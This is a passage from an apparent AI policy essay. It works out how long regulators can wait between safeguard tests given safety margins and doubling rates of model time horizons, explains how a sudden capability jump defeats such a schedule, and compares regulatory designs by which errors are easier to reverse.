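The last design is meant to allow for the fact that models will improve after they are tested. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, already contains elements of this approach. Signatories agree to carry out lighter evaluations at set points, such as after a certain time or amount of extra training, and to include a safety margin for later improvements in capability.

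Suppose that tests show a safeguard to be adequate for models with up to *M* times the time horizon of the model tested. If horizons double every *D* months and the next round of testing takes *T* months, the authority can wait

*D* × log₂ *M* − *T*

months before starting that round. With a fourfold margin, models can double their horizon twice before the safeguard becomes inadequate. If each doubling takes four months, that leaves eight months. At 89 days, METR's estimate in January 2026, it leaves 178 days, or a little under six months. The table subtracts six weeks for testing.

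| Safety margin | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if horizons double every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 months | 1.4 months |
| Fourfold | 6.5 months | 4.3 months |
| Eightfold | 10.5 months | 7.3 months |

The developer also needs time to strengthen a safeguard that fails. If this took two months, a fourfold margin would leave only 4.5 months at the slower rate and 2.3 at the faster one. A wider margin gives the developer more time but burdens legitimate users more, since the developer has to restrict today's model as if it were much more capable.

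Errors in the first measurement can use up the margin immediately. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an upper limit of 66 hours. A fourfold margin above 12 hours covers models with time horizons up to 48 hours, so the safeguard might have been inadequate on the day of the test. A cautious authority would start from 66 hours and require a safeguard that worked up to 264. Time horizons are also measured mostly on software tasks, so a safeguard against biological weapons would need a different measure and probably a different schedule.

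### When a jump defeats the schedule

The calculation depends on steady growth. Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours, its safeguard is adequate up to 40, and horizons double every four months. The authority schedules new results for month eight, when the horizon should reach 40 hours. After three months the best horizon should be about 17 hours, but a new training method then multiplies it by five, to 84. The safeguard is already inadequate, and the authority won't find out for another five months.

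If the new method had only doubled the horizon, it would have used up one of the two doublings in the margin, and the safeguard would have lasted four months in total. A jump of fourfold or more uses up the whole margin at once. Monthly tests would shorten the delay before anyone noticed but wouldn't prevent the gap. The schedule therefore works only for surprises smaller than its margin, which is why Google DeepMind's limit on the size of tolerable surprises matters so much here.

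An authority could ask for a wider margin, one that allows for a fivefold jump as well as eight months of growth. The safeguard would then have to work at twenty times the tested horizon, which is 200 hours for a 10-hour model. Few developers would accept such heavy restrictions because of a jump that might not happen.

Testing every new model before release, in addition to the scheduled tests, is cheaper and would catch a jump in capability from a new model. It wouldn't help if outsiders found a much better way to use a released model, or if a developer used a new model internally before testing it. An authority would need incident reports and the power to order an immediate retest in these cases.

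### Which errors are easier to reverse

Under any of these designs, a rule can turn out too strict or too lax. If it is too strict, legislators can relax it, and companies will mostly have lost time and money. But if a lax rule lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model, tightening the rule later can't recall the copies or undo an attack carried out with them.

Strict rules can still do lasting damage. A start-up that closes because it can't afford an audit won't reopen when the legislature exempts it, and patients may have gone without a treatment that a restricted model would have helped find. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that early policy choices shape later ones, so a rule meant to be temporary may survive for years. For the most severe dangers, though, a rule that is too strict is usually easier to correct than one that is too lax, provided the law sets a date for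 its own review.

| Design | If the reset view is right | If the continuity view is right | If the stable-state view is right | Error that is easier to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Misses small models with new dangers | Drifts out of date, catching ordinary models and missing efficient ones | Works if compute still tracks danger | Covering too many models, since legislators can exempt some later |
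| Threshold an agency can revise | The agency may adjust the number when the measure itself is wrong | Works if revisions keep up with progress | Brings legal uncertainty for little benefit | Setting the number too low, since the agency can raise it |
| Duties on the company | Reaches new dangers at large developers but misses small ones | Works until smaller developers reach dangerous levels | Companies keep paying for scrutiny that has little left to find | Covering a harmless company, since the duties can end |
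| Recurring outside audits | Companies may pass against criteria that omit the new danger | Work if findings lapse when models change | Repeat costly work and find little new | Auditing too often, since authorities can lengthen the interval |
| Safety margin and retesting | Fails at once if a jump exceeds the margin | Works if the estimated growth rate is roughly right | Restricts models more than necessary until tests show the plateau | Setting too wide a margin, since the next test can justify a narrower one |
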